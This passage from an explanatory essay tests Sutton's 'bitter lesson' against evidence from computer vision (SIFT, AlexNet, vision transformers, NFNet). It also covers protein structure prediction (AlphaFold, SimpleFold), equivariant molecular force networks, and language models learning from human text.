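1. The program blurs the image by increasing amounts and subtracts neighbouring versions from each other. It looks for points that are brighter or darker than all 26 of their neighbours, eight in the same difference image and nine in each of the next two. The amount of blur at which a point stands out shows how large the detail is.
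2. It discards faint points, and points on a straight edge, because their position along the edge is uncertain. In one of Lowe's examples, this cuts 832 points to 536.
3. It finds the main direction in which brightness changes around each point and measures everything else relative to that direction, so that turning the image makes no difference.
4. It takes a grid of 16 × 16 samples around the point and divides it into 16 squares. In each square it adds up the brightness changes in eight directions, which gives 16 × 8 = 128 numbers.
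5. It scales the 128 numbers to a standard total length, cuts any number above 0.2 down to 0.2, and scales them again.

Suppose the pixel to the right of a sample is 30 units brighter than the one to its left, and the pixel above is 40 units brighter than the one below. The brightness change has a strength of √(30² + 40²) = 50 and points 53 degrees above the horizontal. Adding 20 to every pixel changes neither number. Doubling the contrast doubles every strength, but the scaling in step 5 cancels that out.

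Lowe took the idea for step 4 from a model of nerve cells in the visual cortex, which respond to an edge at a certain angle even if the edge moves slightly. He then settled the details by experiment. He chose the limit of 0.2 using pictures of the same objects under different lights, and he found that a finer grid or more directions could make matching worse.

To recognise a category such as "dog", researchers summarised an image's SIFT descriptions as one long list of numbers and trained a classifier on it. The classifier learned how to weigh the SIFT measurements, but it could not learn new ways to measure the image.

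### What convolution assumes

A convolutional network also detects local changes in brightness, but it learns which ones to detect. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) explains that each unit in a layer applies the same small filter to a different part of the input.

A convolutional network can find an edge by moving a small filter along a row of pixels. Suppose the pixels have values 10, 10, 10, 80, 80, 80 and the filter has weights −1, 0 and 1. At each position, the network multiplies three neighbouring pixels by the corresponding weights and adds the results. The sums are 0, 70, 70 and 0, and the large numbers mark the edge. SIFT uses the same subtraction with weights that Lowe fixed, whereas a convolutional network starts with random weights and adjusts them during training.

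The number of weights shows how much convolution assumes. Suppose a layer turns a grey image of 224 × 224 pixels into a grid of outputs of the same size:

| What each output may depend on | Weights in the layer |
|---|---|
| Every pixel | 2.5 billion |
| Only the 3 × 3 pixels around it | about 450,000 |
| Only the 3 × 3 pixels around it, with the same weights everywhere | 9 |

The step from the first row to the second assumes that nearby pixels should be interpreted together, and the step to the last row assumes that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. Real layers use many filters, and later layers combine the outputs of earlier ones, so the network can detect edges first and then combine them into eyes and faces.

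Neither assumption is exactly true of photographs, since distant parts of a scene can be related and the sky is usually at the top. But convolution assumes less than SIFT, which also assumes that turning, resizing or brightening an object does not change what it is. A convolutional network has to learn that from examples.

### The 2012 ImageNet contest

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. In its 2012 contest, programs had to sort images into 1,000 categories after training on about 1.3 million examples. A program could make five guesses per image, and the image counted as an error if none was right. The table shows each team's best entry from ImageNet's published results.

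| Team | Approach | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| SuperVision (Toronto) | Convolutional network, with extra training images | 15.3% |
| SuperVision | Convolutional network, contest images only | 16.4% |
| ISI (Tokyo) | SIFT and three other hand-designed features | 26.2% |
| Oxford | SIFT and colour features | 27.0% |
| Xerox and INRIA | SIFT and colour features | 27.1% |
| Amsterdam | Colour features | 29.6% |
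| INRIA and Xerox, a separate entry | SIFT and colour features | 34.5% |

AlexNet, the network built by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, made 37% fewer errors than the runner-up when both were trained on the same images. ImageNet's later analysis found that it outperformed the runner-up in nearly all categories. AlexNet had five convolutional layers, three fully connected layers and 60 million weights, and it learned directly from pixels. Training took about a week on two graphics chips.

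Companies had been using convolutional networks since the 1990s, so convolution, a human-designed prior, had existed for years without winning. AlexNet's designers had more data, much faster chips and a new technique, dropout, that kept the network from memorising its training images. The result fits Sutton's account well, although it does not show how much each change contributed.

Another part of the contest, distinguishing dog breeds, shows how specific hand-built knowledge could become. A team from Jena wrote a dog-head detector that looked for three circles in a triangle, two for the eyes and one for the nose. The team reported that the detector failed on dogs with dark fur, in bad light, and when the head was out of the picture. Jena came last of three teams, behind two that relied on general-purpose features.

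### The vision transformer

Eight years later, Google researchers removed most of the assumptions built into convolution. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut each image into square patches and gave them to a transformer as if they were words in a sentence. With patches of 16 × 16 pixels, a 224 × 224 image becomes a sequence of 196 patches.

In each layer, the transformer compares every patch with every other one and computes a weighted average of information from all of them for each patch. If a tail patch has a weight of 0.3 in the average for an ear patch, it contributes 30% of that average, however far apart the two are. A convolutional network needs several layers to combine information from distant patches.

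The network starts with no information about which patches are neighbours. It learns a list of numbers for each position, and after training, nearby positions have similar lists. Dosovitskiy and colleagues tested whether building in rows and columns improves accuracy. With only five labelled examples per category, accuracy was 61.4% without any information about position, 64.2% with the patches numbered in order, and 64.0% with rows and columns built in. Rows and columns gave no improvement over numbering the patches, evidently because the network had learned the layout well enough by itself.

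Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2020), in *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words*, trained transformers on three collections of labelled images and then adapted them to ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Kolesnikov, Beyer and colleagues (2019), in *Big Transfer (BiT)*, had done the same with a large ResNet, a convolutional network with many layers. Accuracy here is the share of images for which the model's first guess is right.

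| Images in pretraining | Best vision transformer | Large ResNet | Transformer's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million | 77.9% | 81.3% | −3.4 |
| 14 million | 85.2% | 85.4% | −0.2 |
| 300 million | 88.0% | 87.5% | +0.5 |

The two groups used different settings, so the small differences in the lower rows mean little on their own. In a closer comparison, Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained both kinds of network on random subsets of the largest collection. A small transformer did much worse than a ResNet that used similar compute on 9 million images but better on 90 million, so the crossover lies somewhere between those sizes.

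When data is scarce, many solutions fit the training images, including ones that recognise a cat only when it is on the left of the image. Convolution rules these out in advance, while a transformer may learn one of them. When trained on 1.3 million images, larger transformers did worse than smaller ones, which suggests that the larger ones were memorising. With hundreds of millions of images, cats appear in every position, so the data rules out the bad solutions. Convolution then adds little, and it still makes distant parts of an image harder to relate.

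The transformers also needed two to four times less compute than the ResNets for the same accuracy. Hybrids, which put convolutional layers in front of a transformer, nearly halved the compute at smaller scale but saved none at larger scale. One hybrid reached 84.9% on ImageNet with 106 × 10^18 operations of pretraining, while a pure transformer needed 196 × 10^18 to reach 84.4%. Among the larger models, a hybrid and a pure transformer both reached 87.1%, and the hybrid used 6% more compute. Sutton's argument predicts that the compute saved by a built-in prior will shrink with scale, as it did here.

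### Convolution at equal compute

Later work made the crossover look less like a fixed property of the two designs. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025), a thesis on efficient networks, reports that ResNets caught up with the first vision transformers once researchers trained them with modern methods. It also says that Hugo Touvron and colleagues challenged the claim that transformers need huge datasets. One of their transformers reached 83.1% using only ImageNet's 1.3 million images, according to figures in *CoAtNet* (2021). That is five points more than Dosovitskiy's transformer of the same size.

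Touvron's group did this mainly by training on heavily altered copies of the images. But people decide which alterations leave the label unchanged. Kolesnikov and colleagues note that flipping images would ruin a task in which the network must report which way an object faces. The training examples therefore supplied part of the knowledge that convolution builds into the network. This kind of help can also become less useful with scale. Kolesnikov and colleagues found that blending pairs of images helped when they adapted the network to medium-sized datasets but was useless in pretraining, probably because they already had plenty of data.

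Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, object that many comparisons used the original ResNet, which was a weak baseline by then. They trained an unmodified NFNet, a purely convolutional design from 2021, on about four billion labelled images.

| Network | Type | Pretraining compute (thousand TPU-v4 core-hours) | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | 110 | 90.3–90.4% |
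| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 120 | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 130 | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 280 | 90.45% |

The transformers' scores come from other papers, and the compute figures are estimates. NFNet also runs more efficiently on this type of chip than on others. Scores this close to the test's maximum may not reflect real differences between the models. But NFNet's error on held-out images kept falling as a power law in compute, with no sign of the plateau that Dosovitskiy and colleagues had seen in ResNets.

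Smith and colleagues conclude that their work "reinforces the bitter lesson", because compute and data matter most for any sensibly designed network. Their results support Sutton's main claim, but they give less support to his claim that built-in knowledge holds back progress, since convolution had not held NFNet back. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) likewise found that ConvNeXt, a modernised convolutional network, matched or outperformed transformers of similar size after large-scale pretraining. *CoAtNet* reports the highest score of all, 90.88%, for a hybrid network that used about two-thirds of the compute of the largest transformer in the table.

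### Vision models in 2025 and 2026

Transformers have since become the usual choice for the largest vision models, but convolutional networks are still used. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with seven billion weights on unlabeled images. They then used it to train smaller networks for everyday use, including both transformers and convolutional ConvNeXt networks.

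Scale alone was not enough, because in models with more than about 300 million weights, long training made the descriptions of individual image regions worse. Siméoni and colleagues had to design a new training method to prevent this. The method encodes nothing about particular objects, so it is a kind of human design that Sutton accepts.

The smaller networks can be compared fairly directly because they learned from the same large model. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) adapted a ConvNeXt and a transformer to seven sets of chest X-rays. At the higher of the two resolutions listed for both networks, ConvNeXt scored higher on five sets, the same on one and lower on one, with gaps of at most one point.

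On three-dimensional medical scans, the better architecture depends more clearly on the task. Harsy, Wald and colleagues (2026), in *nnFoundation*, pretrained a convolutional network and a transformer on the same 2.1 million scans and tested them on a wide range of tasks. The convolutional network was better at outlining organs and tumours and at locating abnormalities, while the transformer was better at classifying whole scans, finding similar ones and helping to write reports.

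Harsy and colleagues attribute this difference to the designs themselves and argue that large-scale pretraining increased it. Their explanation is plausible for outlining, because whether a pixel belongs to a tumour depends heavily on the pixels around it. It is weaker for classification, where an older convolutional model trained with a different objective had almost the same average score as the transformer. The training objective may therefore matter as much as the design.

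Earlier general-purpose models had done worse at outlining than nnU-Net, a program that adjusts a convolutional design to each dataset and trains it from scratch. The new convolutional model was the only pretrained model in the comparison to beat nnU-Net. It improved further when its developers adjusted it to each dataset using rules they had written, so human design still helped after pretraining.

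### Brooks's reply to Sutton

The roboticist Rodney Brooks answered Sutton's essay within days in *A Better Lesson*. He argues that deep learning's success with images is a poor example of doing without human knowledge, because people designed convolution to handle objects that can appear anywhere in the frame. Making a network learn to do this would increase the computation needed for training by "many orders of magnitude".

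The vision transformer tested that prediction and contradicted it. It learned most spatial relations from data, yet needed less compute than the ResNets and about as much as NFNet. It did need more data, though better training later reduced the amount. The test is imperfect because a vision transformer still processes every patch with the same weights.

Brooks also argues that people still supplied knowledge, but now through the choice of network, the training images and the labels. He calls it "sleight of hand" to ignore this work. In his example, a network mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. He says people would not make this mistake because they know that stop signs are red and can recognise red in any light. A designer could build in that ability directly, and Brooks sees teaching it through millions of labelled pictures as just another way of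 building it in.

In 2019 this was a fair description of the field. ImageNet depended on people to choose 1,000 categories and label the pictures. But labels have since become much less important. Google labelled its collection of 300 million images automatically, and about 20% of the labels were wrong, yet networks trained on it were better than those trained on smaller collections. Dosovitskiy and colleagues tried training without labels, by having the network predict hidden patches of images, and its accuracy was four percentage points lower than with labels. By 2025, methods without labels were as accurate on ImageNet as methods with them.

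People still choose the training images. Siméoni and colleagues list finding useful data in unlabelled collections as an unsolved problem, and they added some of ImageNet's carefully chosen images to their training set. People also decide what a vision system is for, such as finding tumours or reading road signs.

Brooks also argued that researchers should count all the resources a solution uses, including electricity and human ingenuity, and he warned that progress in chips was slowing. Some chip designers at the time expected the computation on a single chip to double only every twenty years. But performance per dollar, which matters more to Sutton's argument, has kept growing quickly. Brooks was right that the largest training runs would become too expensive for universities, but this restricts who can use general methods without making the methods less effective.

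Sutton acknowledges that modern networks still use convolution, but this is consistent with the essay's historical claim, which is only that successful systems contain less and less human knowledge. SIFT needed a long list of formulas and thresholds, convolution needs two broad assumptions, and the vision transformer weakens even those. Convolution also took little labour to add and left the network simple enough to benefit from more compute. But these points do not support Sutton's advice against building in ideas about space and symmetry, since networks that kept convolution did about as well as those that dropped it.

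A commenter on Brooks's post thought both men were right, and suggested that built-in knowledge should rule out wrong solutions without ruling out correct ones. SIFT fails this test because it discards colour and much of the fine detail before learning begins, and no classifier can recover them. Convolution comes much closer to passing, because a network with enough layers can still relate distant parts of an image and learn where position matters.

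## Protein structure and molecular forces

Molecules obey some symmetries exactly, whereas the assumptions behind convolution are only roughly true of photographs. For example, rotating a molecule does not change how strongly its atoms attract and repel one another. Laboratory measurements are also slow and expensive, so data can be scarce. Both facts should favour human-designed priors, which makes molecules a harder test of Sutton's advice against building in symmetry.

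### The CASP competition

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and its function depends on that shape. Biologists can read the amino acid sequence from DNA, but finding the shape by experiment takes months or years. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) reported in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* that about 100,000 proteins had known structures, compared with billions of known sequences. The protein-structure problem is to predict the shape from the sequence.

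Since 1994, researchers have tested their programs in CASP (Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction), a competition held every two years. *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy* explains that entrants receive sequences whose structures other groups are still working out by experiment. The programs therefore cannot have trained on the answers, and independent assessors score their predictions.

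The main score is GDT, short for global distance test. Assessors lay the predicted shape over the true one and find the percentage of amino acids within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. (An ångström, or Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide.) GDT is the average of the four percentages. If 50%, 70%, 90% and 98% of the amino acids fall within the four limits, the score is 77.

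Prediction accuracy rose slowly from the mid-1990s to 2016, and predictions for difficult proteins remained poor. DeepMind's first AlphaFold then won CASP in 2018, and a completely redesigned AlphaFold 2 won in 2020. CASP ranks entrants by adding up z-scores, which measure how far each prediction is above or below the average entry. *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* gives the 2018 totals as 52.8 for AlphaFold and 36.6 for the runner-up, and *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* gives 244.0 and 92.1 for 2020. The two years used different proteins, so the totals can be compared only within each year. In 2020, AlphaFold 2's median error in the position of the protein's backbone was 0.96 Å, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 Å for the next best method.

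### What AlphaFold 2's designers built in

One older approach to predicting a protein's structure was to simulate the physical forces that fold it. This needed too much computation even for proteins of moderate size, and the models of the forces were not accurate enough. Another approach was to look for clues to the structure in the evolutionary history of proteins. The design of AlphaFold 2's neural network combines ideas from both.

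The evolutionary clues come from an *alignment*, a table that lines up the sequences of related proteins from many species. Suppose two amino acids touch in the folded protein, one with a positive charge and the other with a negative one. A mutation that reverses one charge would push them apart, unless a second mutation reverses the other. The two positions therefore tend to change together across species, which suggests they are close in space. The designers hid parts of the alignment during training and had the network fill them in, so that it learned the relationships itself, without a hand-written formula for detecting such pairs.

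The network also keeps a second table, with an entry for every pair of amino acids that describes how the two are related in space. If amino acid A is 5 Å from B, and B is 6 Å from C, then A and C can be at most 11 Å apart, so an entry that implies 20 Å must be wrong. In a *triangle update*, the network revises the entry for each pair using the entries that pair each of the two with a third amino acid. This encourages consistent distances but does not enforce them.

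The last part of the network treats each amino acid as a separate rigid piece with its own position and orientation. Its geometry-aware attention places points around each piece and passes more information between pieces whose points are close together. Rotating the whole protein doesn't change the distances between these points, so the protein's overall orientation doesn't affect the calculation.

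The designers left out some true facts as well. They gave the network no formula for hydrogen bonds, which hold much of a protein's shape together, but it learned to build them anyway. Real amino acids are joined in a chain, but the designers allowed them to separate during the computation, which let the network correct every part of the structure at once. A final step used a conventional model of the forces to restore the correct chemistry, but it did not make the predictions more accurate.

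Jumper and colleagues removed various components of the system and concluded that many mechanisms contributed to its accuracy. The triangle updates come in two kinds, one based on attention and one on multiplication. Networks with either kind alone still produced accurate structures, but networks with both were more accurate.

Leaving one large sequence database out of the alignments lowered the average GDT on the CASP proteins by 0.4, and leaving out another lowered it by 0.7, but leaving out both lowered it by 6.1. Accuracy hardly changed for most proteins, but it changed by more than 20 points for a few. Accuracy fell substantially when an alignment had fewer than about 30 sequences, and sequences beyond about 100 added little. The network seems to need the alignment to find a protein's rough shape, but needs it much less to refine that shape.

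### AlphaFold 3 and SimpleFold

Later designers removed some of this structure. In *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) extended the system to proteins combined with other molecules, such as DNA and drugs. *The transformative impact of AI-enabled AlphaFold 3* reports that the designers replaced the main part of the network with a simpler one and kept or improved its accuracy. According to Brehmer and colleagues, the AlphaFold 3 team found no benefit in building rotational symmetry into the network and trained it on transformed copies of the data instead. AlphaFold 3 kept the table of pairs and the triangle updates.

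Apple's *SimpleFold* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) dropped those too, and used standard transformer blocks like the ones in image generators. It starts with the atoms in random positions and moves them step by step into a structure. In training, the program mixes an atom's true position with a random one, and the network predicts the direction from the random position to the true one. For example, if an atom's true coordinate is 8 and its random one is 2, the point a quarter of the way between them is 3.5, and the correct prediction is 8 − 2 = 6.

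Wang and colleagues compared SimpleFold with earlier models on 183 proteins from the CAMEO22 benchmark and 70 from the 2020 CASP contest. SimpleFold and ESMFold use no alignments and rely instead on a protein language model, a network that has learned patterns from many protein sequences.

| Model | Alignments | Table of pairs | Average GDT, CAMEO22 | Average GDT, CASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Yes | Yes | 84.4 | 78.3 |
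| ESMFold | No | Yes | 82.6 | 62.2 |
| SimpleFold, 3 billion weights | No | No | 80.2 | 63.9 |
| SimpleFold, 1.6 billion weights | No | No | 79.9 | 63.0 |
| SimpleFold, 100 million weights | No | No | 74.6 | 51.3 |

SimpleFold came close to AlphaFold 2 on the easier set but was 14 points behind on the harder one. AlphaFold 2's alignments of related sequences seem to matter more than its architecture, because ESMFold kept a similar architecture and was still 16 points behind. The alignments are closer to data than to design, although people had to realise that related sequences reveal structure.

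Larger versions of SimpleFold did better, as Sutton would expect, but the gains shrank. The largest version had almost twice as many weights as the next largest and was trained on over four times as many structures, yet it scored less than one point higher on either test set.

SimpleFold also depends on models whose specialised design it does not use. It trained on about 160,000 experimental structures and nearly 9 million predicted ones from public databases of AlphaFold 2 and ESMFold output. Some of the knowledge built into those models may have reached SimpleFold through these examples, much as Stockfish learned from Leela's evaluations. AlphaFold 2 had also trained partly on an earlier version's predictions, but Jumper and colleagues report that it could reach high accuracy from experimental structures alone. SimpleFold shows that a general network can absorb what specialised ones have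 learned, which is a weaker result than learning it from experimental structures alone.

### Equivariance

A network is *equivariant* to rotation if rotating its input rotates its output in the same way. Suppose one atom is at (0, 0), another is at (2, 0), and the force on the first is (3, 0), towards the second. After a quarter turn, the second atom is at (0, 2), and the force must be (0, 3). If an equivariant network predicts the first force correctly, it must also predict the second correctly. An *unconstrained* network has to learn this rule from examples, and might predict (0.2, 2.9) instead. The energy of the pair is a single number that doesn't change under rotation, so it is *invariant*.

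Brehmer and colleagues measured the effect of this rule at different scales. They simulated 400,000 scenes in which three to ten rigid objects fell and collided. A standard transformer and an equivariant transformer of similar design each had to predict an object's next position from its positions at two earlier moments. Even the standard transformer had a built-in prior, since the designers made both networks move each object as a rigid whole, which had substantially improved accuracy in early tests.

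With ample data, the lowest error each could reach with C operations of training compute was

standard: 1.03 / C^0.268

equivariant: 0.14 / C^0.236

Over the tested range of 10^16 to 10^19 operations, the equivariant network had about half the standard network's error. Halving the standard network's error takes 2^(1/0.268) times the compute, so the symmetry had a compute multiplier of about 13. The fitted curves would cross near 10^27 operations, but the margins of error on the two exponents overlap, so the curves may never meet.

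These counts also overstate the equivariant network's efficiency. Its many small operations use graphics chips poorly, and two networks with the same nominal compute could differ in training time by up to a factor of ten. Much of the multiplier could disappear in practice unless engineers write faster code for the equivariant network.

### Comparisons on molecular forces

Chemists simulate how molecules move by calculating the force on every atom at each moment. Quantum-mechanical programs do this accurately but slowly, so researchers train neural networks to reproduce their results. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found their strongest evidence for built-in symmetry in this task. Their most richly equivariant network had a much steeper scaling curve than the unconstrained network, and two designs with less symmetry fell between them. The advantage grew with scale whether they measured operations or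 training time, so slow code does not explain it.

But the four networks differed in more than symmetry. Some combined information from more atoms at a time, and the unconstrained one was a basic network that performed worse with more layers. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh had tried standard transformers but could not train them stably.

Unconstrained networks have since improved greatly. *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues, 2026) compared an unconstrained transformer called PET with eSEN, the design with the steepest slope in Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's study. In a test of finding stable materials, PET scored 0.924 and eSEN 0.925. PET predicted energies more accurately on all seven sets of molecules tested and forces more accurately on five, while eSEN predicted forces more accurately for water and for amino acids in solution. PET needed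 three times as many passes through the molecular data, but each pass took less compute, and Bigi and colleagues estimate that training the two required about the same compute overall. If lack of built-in symmetry alone caused the shallow slope that Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured, PET should have performed much worse than eSEN. But Bigi and colleagues did not measure slopes, so their results don't show which design would perform better with more compute.

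Qu, Wood and colleagues (2026) tested a milder prior in *A recipe for scalable attention-based MLIPs*. Their network learns rotational symmetry from data. They trained two sizes of it, with and without ready-made descriptions of the angles and distances between atoms, on 4 million and 102 million molecular structures. Lower numbers in the results are better.

| Weights | Training structures | Force error with descriptions | Force error without | Energy error with | Energy error without |
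|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 4 million | 9.35 | 10.21 (+9%) | 1.46 | 1.75 (+20%) |
| 85 million | 4 million | 6.88 | 7.55 (+10%) | 1.16 | 1.25 (+8%) |
| 35 million | 102 million | 6.61 | 7.22 (+9%) | 0.85 | 0.98 (+15%) |
| 85 million | 102 million | 5.10 | 5.23 (+3%) | 0.67 | 0.64 (−4%) |

The descriptions nearly stopped improving force predictions, and made energy predictions slightly worse, only when both the network and the dataset were large. They still helped the small network when it was trained on more data, perhaps because it lacked the capacity to learn the angles without them. The larger network also ran more than three times as fast without the descriptions. By contrast, removing attention between all pairs of atoms, a general mechanism, raised the large network's force error on the larger dataset from 5.23 to 6.15.

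A plain transformer can learn even more. *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors* (Kreiman, Bai and colleagues, 2025) gave one only each atom's type and coordinates, plus overall properties such as charge. In the transformer's early layers, attention between atoms fell roughly with the inverse square of distance, as electrical forces do. Attention dropped at about 6–12 Å, the range beyond which designers of other networks usually ignore neighbours. With a billion weights, the transformer was competitive on some accuracy measures with a physics-based network that had the same training compute.

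### Exact laws and scarce measurements

The way designers build a true symmetry into a network can create an error floor, even though the symmetry itself does not. Equivariant networks describe an atom's surroundings with a limited number of angular patterns, from coarse to fine. In the most direct method, computation grows with the sixth power of the finest level, so doubling that level takes 64 times the computation, and designers usually leave out the finer patterns.

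Abbott, Pegolo and colleagues (2026), in *Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties*, show how this can hurt accuracy. They trained equivariant networks to predict electronic properties of gold, whose atoms sit in such regular surroundings that the coarse patterns almost cancel out. Networks without fine enough patterns often did no better on new structures than predicting zero, while versions of PET with similar numbers of weights learned nearly all the properties. The equivariant networks obeyed the law of rotation exactly, but limiting their patterns to save computation ruled out correct answers.

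Laws also differ greatly in how hard they are to learn. Bigi and colleagues estimate how many transformed copies of a structure a network would need to learn each one, if a difference of 0.1 Å matters:

| Change that leaves the energy the same | Copies needed |
|---|---|
| Mirror-image inversion | 2 |
| Rotation | about 20,000 |
| Swapping the labels of 30 neighbouring atoms | 30!, or about 10^32 |
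| Moving the whole structure through open space | no finite number |

A network can learn rotation from a large dataset, which already contains similar groups of atoms seen from many directions. It could not learn the last two laws from any dataset, and almost all current designs, including PET, build them in. Most of the dispute is therefore about rotation, the law that a network has a realistic chance of learning at scale.

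Energy conservation is another difficult case. If a network predicts forces directly, an atom moved around a closed loop can return with more energy than it started with. Such networks run two to three times as fast as those that derive forces from a predicted energy, but Bigi and colleagues found that they often did worse in practical simulations, even when their test errors were just as low. They recommend predicting forces directly mainly in early training, then fine-tuning the network to derive forces from the slope of a predicted energy. This confirms part of the case for exact laws, since a small average error can hide a violation that builds up over a long simulation.

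Small violations of rotational symmetry seem less harmful. Abbott and colleagues found that PET's symmetry errors generally shrank as the network grew, and that averaging the answers of several networks reduced them further. They then examined molecules whose vibration spectra PET predicted badly. These predictions varied with the molecule's orientation, but averaging over orientations appreciably changed the prediction for only one molecule. The failures were concentrated on kinds of molecule that were rare in the training data, including one with a single training example, so the network needed more examples of these molecules rather than better handling of rotation.

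Data scarcity affects the two problems differently. The force networks learn from quantum-mechanical calculations, so researchers can produce more examples by using more compute, as a Go program does by playing more games. Qu and colleagues used a dataset of over 100 million of these calculations. People supplied the physics, but the network learns it from examples, so its design stays general. Under these conditions, the evidence from 2026 mostly favours Sutton's position on rotation, although the slopes that Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured are an exception that nobody has fully explained.

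Protein structure prediction still depends on experimental data. Predicted structures can provide many more training examples, but they carry over the errors of the models that made them, and there are no rules, as there are in a game, to expose those errors. Jumper and colleagues credit the geometry in AlphaFold 2's design with helping it learn efficiently from so few experimental structures. By the time SimpleFold arrived, AlphaFold 2 had already used those structures to produce millions of predicted ones, so SimpleFold's success does not show that a general transformer could have succeeded without those predictions.

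## Language models and mathematical proof

Language models depend on human examples even more than SimpleFold depended on AlphaFold 2's predictions. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next *token*, a word or part of a word, in a very large body of text. It uses the transformer, a general design that researchers also apply to images and molecules. It improves with more compute, and in that respect it is the kind of method Sutton recommends. But people wrote most of the text, so language models confirm the bitter lesson only if learning from human writing differs from having human knowledge built in.

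### Human text as a prior

In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton said that language models are "clearly a way of using massive computation" but also a way of putting in a lot of human knowledge. He expects them to reach the limits of the available text and then be surpassed by systems that learn from their own experience, which would make language models another instance of the bitter lesson.

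Sutton also objects that a language model has nothing to test its knowledge against. When a chess program predicts that it will win, the result of the game shows whether the prediction was right. A language model predicts what a person would say, and in ordinary use it gets no signal of whether its answer was right. Sutton argues that prior knowledge is an early guess at the truth, so it makes sense only in a system whose goal defines what is right. Patel replies that human text can serve as the prior and that developers can add the goal afterwards. A model that has learned to imitate people gets some answers right, and further training can reward those answers.

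A program's starting skill can determine whether it learns to find proofs by trial and error. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps, with 1,000 possible moves at each step and only one that works. A program that chooses at random finds the proof once in 10^60 attempts, so in practice it never receives a reward to learn from. If it has learned by imitation to choose correctly half the time, it succeeds about once in a million attempts, which a large computer can manage. AlphaGo Zero could learn without imitation because even a game of random moves has a winner, which gives the program a reward to learn from.

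Sutton did not accept Patel's reply. He said that researchers could also have started from human knowledge in every earlier case. He saw nothing wrong with this in principle, but said that in practice researchers became attached to human knowledge and lost to methods that scaled better. He admitted that he was speculating about the psychology. He also treated mathematics as an exception, because it is closer to planning than to learning about the physical world, and a system can have the goal of finding a proof.

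The ICLR blog post *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* makes a stronger case against counting language models as a victory for computation. Sutton's essay is about knowledge that researchers build into a system, not knowledge from the people who made the training data. Unlike chess games, good text has to come from people, and model-generated text still depends on the human writing the model learned from. Developers also select training data to raise scores on particular tests. The post compares this to the old practice of writing hundreds of patterns by hand, except that developers now collect hundreds of examples of each pattern. The comparison is fair about where the knowledge comes from, but adding examples doesn't complicate the learning method, so it avoids one of the main drawbacks Sutton saw in hand-written rules.

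Sutton has since founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that keep learning from experience. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026) summarises their view that synthetic data, meaning training examples that a program generates, is "a big mistake". It also gives Sutton's estimate that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence. According to The Next Web's report on the interview, Sutton argues that no simulation can capture other people's minds or more than a tiny part of the physical world. Somebody also has to decide which data to generate, so synthetic data still depends on human judgement.

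Developers use synthetic data because they are running out of human text. The Next Web cites Epoch AI's projection that they will use up the public supply, about 300 trillion tokens, between 2026 and 2032. Researchers disagree about how well generated text can replace human text. One group found that models deteriorate when they train repeatedly on their own output, and another found that this happens only if the generated text replaces human text instead of adding to it. As The Next Web points out, Sutton's objection is weakest in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the generated answers.

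### Domain-specific tuning and expert guidance

The transformer is a compromise between different kinds of text. Teney and colleagues trained more than 6,000 small models to measure how much this compromise reduces performance. They changed only the *activation functions*, the simple curves that a network applies to the numbers passing through its layers. They replaced the usual fixed curves with two learned from a particular dataset, each defined by 64 points. Twenty models trained in parallel to learn these shared curves. The researchers then kept only the curves' 128 values and used them in a new model trained from scratch.

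The tuned curves improved results on all seven datasets, which covered ordinary English, program code and school mathematics. Curves tuned to Wikipedia or Java code usually helped with other English and code. Curves tuned to one type of mathematics question made models worse at English and code, and most did not help with other types of mathematics question. The gains were modest when a model had to answer many types of question, with accuracy on one mathematics set rising from 88.4% to 89.7% in the larger models. Models that specialised in a single type of question gained 3.5 to 7.5 percentage points.

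When the researchers shuffled the tokens before tuning, the resulting curves worked very poorly, so the useful curves must reflect something about the order of the text, not just token frequency. But the models had only 40 to 120 million weights, far fewer than the language models people use, and nobody knows whether the gains last at larger scale. The curves also came from training, so the study supports specialised inductive biases without showing that people should design them.

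Rozanov, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *The FIL Hypothesis*, tested human guidance. They asked language models to write GPU kernels, small programs that carry out one operation on a graphics chip. Each model wrote a kernel, received the errors or timings, and tried again. In one version, the prompts also contained expert advice for the current stage of the work. The stages were getting the code to compile, then to run, then to produce correct results, and finally to run faster. The table shows how many of the 100 tasks ended with a correct kernel, averaged over the runs.

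| Model | Feedback only | Feedback and expert advice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 2 | 12 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, with more training on code | 22 | 23 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 9 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-Coder, with more training on code | 18 | 20 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 21 | 33 |

The advice helped every general model, but it added only one or two correct kernels for models with extra training on code. For Qwen, the extra training helped twice as much as the advice. This is close to Sutton's pattern, although people presumably wrote much of the code, so their knowledge would have reached the models through examples instead of instructions. The advice did little to make the kernels faster.

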